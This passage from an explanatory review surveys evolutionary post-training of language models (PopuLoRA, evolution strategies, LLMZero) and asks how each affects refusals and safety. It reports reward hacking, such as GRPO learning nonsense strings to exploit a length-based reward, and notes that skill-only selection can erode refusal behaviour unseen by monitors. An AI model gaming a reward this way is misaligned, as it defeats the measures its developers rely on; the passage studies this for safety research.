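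The experiment's design would suit a safety test. Comparing how the starting model, the eight separate models and the eight linked ones respond to the same harmful prompts would separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. The shared storage also keeps checkpoints from throughout the run, so a developer could find when any change began.

Settings that control the mix of training data deserve particular care, because a search that selects only for skill could shrink the share of any refusal examples a developer included, just as it could shrink an evolving reward for refusals. On Enigmata, the search could change how often a learner trained on each of the 35 puzzle families. In the run with poor initial settings, the weights for these families started at 1 and mostly ended between 0.14 and 5.28.

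### Teachers and students

PopuLoRA, from the company Vmax, makes merging part of the training loop. It trains four teacher adapters and four student adapters on a frozen 7-billion-parameter coding model. Teachers write programming problems, students try to solve them, and a Python program checks the answers. A teacher gets a higher reward when its student fails more often, but no reward if every attempt fails, so it isn't rewarded for writing impossible problems.

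Fitness is a skill rating based on these contests, so it depends on the opponents as well as the learner. Every ten steps, a child of higher-rated members replaces the lowest-rated member of each group. Some children are mutated copies of one parent, while others combine two parents by DARE, by mixing layers, or by task arithmetic with a coefficient above 1.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared the population with a baseline, a single model that writes and solves its own problems. The baseline drifted towards trivial programs it could always solve, while the population's problems became more complex. The population's mean score was 27.0% on recent competitive programming problems, against 17.3% for the baseline, and 69.8% on the mathematics test MATH-500, against 59.4%. Each adapter used as much computation as the baseline, so the whole population used far more. A single teacher with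 a single student already beat the baseline on most benchmarks, so splitting the two roles seems to matter more than evolution does.

PopuLoRA checked that children had kept their parents' abilities by putting the children back into training, where they recovered nearly all of their parents' reward within about 20 steps. That reward comes only from code problems, so a child could pass this test after losing any behaviour those problems don't require. The evaluation covers code and mathematics but not refusals or honesty, so PopuLoRA's effect on safety is also unmeasured.

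### Evolution strategies and flawed rewards

Evolution strategies also score a population, but the population lasts for only one step. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to train every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added a different set of small random changes to each, scored the copies, and updated the original:

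new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised score × random change)

The method raises a weight if the copies in which that weight went up tended to score above average. It is a simpler relative of CMA-ES that uses the same bell curve for every weight instead of learning a shape. It needs no gradients, so it takes little more memory than running the model, although *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that it often requires a lot of processor time.

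Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies exploit flawed rewards less than reinforcement learning does. Their evidence is one task on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Any three characters would have earned the maximum reward for "Name one primary color", where the reference answer was "Red".

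The researchers compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies used no such penalty and never produced nonsense in four runs at each of two settings. But GRPO with a somewhat larger penalty also avoided nonsense, and it earned nearly the same reward as evolution strategies (0.911 against 0.919). On this evidence, evolution strategies spare developers the search for the right penalty.

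The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies reward a whole group of slightly different networks, so a trick that works in only one of them earns little reward. This is plausible for fragile tricks but less reassuring about flaws that are easy to exploit. For example, slightly altered networks could all answer "no solution" to every sliding-tile puzzle. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats selection, like training, as a process that can make a scorer's mistakes more common.

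The comparison with GRPO is also in some doubt. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the arithmetic game Countdown and reached 37.3% with evolution strategies and at most 14.8% with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same model and game and reached 53.0% with evolution strategies and 56.4% with GRPO. They suggest that different implementations, settings or evaluation methods could explain the discrepancy. Because the first GRPO baseline was so weak on this task, the reward-hacking result is harder to trust until someone repeats it.

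### Forgetting what the score leaves out

Replies to Qiu and colleagues have concentrated on forgetting rather than reward hacking. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The HellaSwag score stayed steady with GRPO, but with evolution strategies it kept falling after the Countdown score had stopped improving, and ended about 10% below its peak.

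Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in a row, using either evolution strategies or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far. The model's general knowledge score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. Its instruction-following score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

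Hoy and colleagues explain the long distance as a random walk. With only 30 copies and billions of weights, most of each update lies in directions that make no difference to the score, and nothing corrects it. In those directions,

squared distance moved ∝ α² × number of weights × number of steps / number of copies

Random drift can change refusals even when they don't covary with skill, whereas selection changes them only when they do. The change could go in either direction, as the opposite movements of knowledge and instruction following suggest. None of these experiments tested refusals or honesty, so they don't show whether drift affects safety training.

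Qiu's laboratory, at the company Cognizant, has answered the criticism. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, argue that the lost performance often recovers as training continues, and that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. They also add a term that pulls the weights back towards the original at every step:

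new weights = old weights + α × update − α × λ × (old weights − original weights)

It works like a very small dose of merging back, repeated throughout training.

### Safety inside the reward

The same laboratory then used this anchored version to restore safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) starts with VibeThinker-3B, a small model that other developers had trained heavily for reasoning. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe output on 15.4% of attempts at harmful prompts, compared with 10.5% for the general chat model it came from.

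The training set had just 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers. On harmful requests, three quarters of the reward depended on the safety of the final answer and one quarter on the safety of the visible reasoning. On harmless requests, the model was rewarded for being helpful. During training, the model received a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, because otherwise all 30 copies might fail a hard prompt and their scores would not show how to improve the model. The team removed the instruction for the test, which used 200 other harmful prompts with eight answers to each.

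| Model | Unsafe output (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| Evolution strategies, anchored | 9.9 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 |

This study properly measured safety before and after training, and included safety in the fitness score. The most informative comparison is between the two evolutionary versions, which differed only in the anchor and scored 3.8 points apart (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). The version without the anchor improved on the original model by an amount that could have been chance. The GRPO run used different training prompts and a different budget, so its result is weak evidence about which method is better.

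Latif and colleagues trained each version only once and used the same judge to supply the rewards and score the test. They had tried earlier versions of the method on the same test prompts, and they had no adequate test of over-refusal. The experiment repaired a model after reasoning training had finished, so it doesn't show what happens to refusals when evolution strategies select for a skill.

### Agents that run the training loop

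In all of these systems, fixed rules determine what happens to a candidate. Some developers now let AI agents decide instead. Xu and colleagues mention several projects in which agents use experimental results to guide post-training, including PostTrainBench, AutoTrainess and EvoTrainer. They also tried letting a language model make the decisions in their own population, and found this approach fragile and very sensitive to the wording of the model's instructions.

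Amazon's LLMZero, which Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMZERO*, gives the agents a narrower job. It grows a tree of training runs, each of which can continue from an earlier run's checkpoint:

1. A search rule picks a promising run.
2. A "proposer" agent reads its metrics, looks at plots of its training curves, and chooses new settings and a checkpoint to resume from.
3. The new run trains. Every 15 minutes, a second agent compares its curves with those of the best finished run and can stop it.
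4. The run's validation score goes back into the tree and guides the next choice.

In a chemistry task, answers were growing longer and the model was moving rapidly away from its original behaviour, with no gain on validation, so the proposer raised the penalty for this drift fivefold. The validation score then rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. The second agent stopped 62% of all runs early.

With Qwen3-4B and up to 16 runs per task, LLMZero scored 58.5% on a science test and 42.6% on questions about research papers. The better of random and grid search scored 55.8% and 39.0%, and a general-purpose coding agent that managed the training itself scored 56.6% and 40.2%. Each test had 500 questions, so LLMZero's leads of about two points over the coding agent could be due to chance. Its cost advantage was clearer, with $48 in model fees compared with $3,545 for the agent.

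People chose the data and reward functions and wrote explanations of the metrics for the agents. Between rounds, the agents inspect rewards, validation scores, gradient sizes and the distance from the original model. Neither people nor agents check how a candidate answers a harmful request at any step in the workflow. Fitness was validation performance on chemistry, research papers, music theory and science, and the main results include no test of refusals or honesty, so LLMZero's effect on safety is also unmeasured.

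The distance from the original model comes closest to a warning signal, since a large jump shows that behaviour is changing. But the training process measures this distance on answers to the training tasks. A model's answers to harmful requests could change while its answers to chemistry questions stayed close to the original's, and the agents' plots would not show the change.
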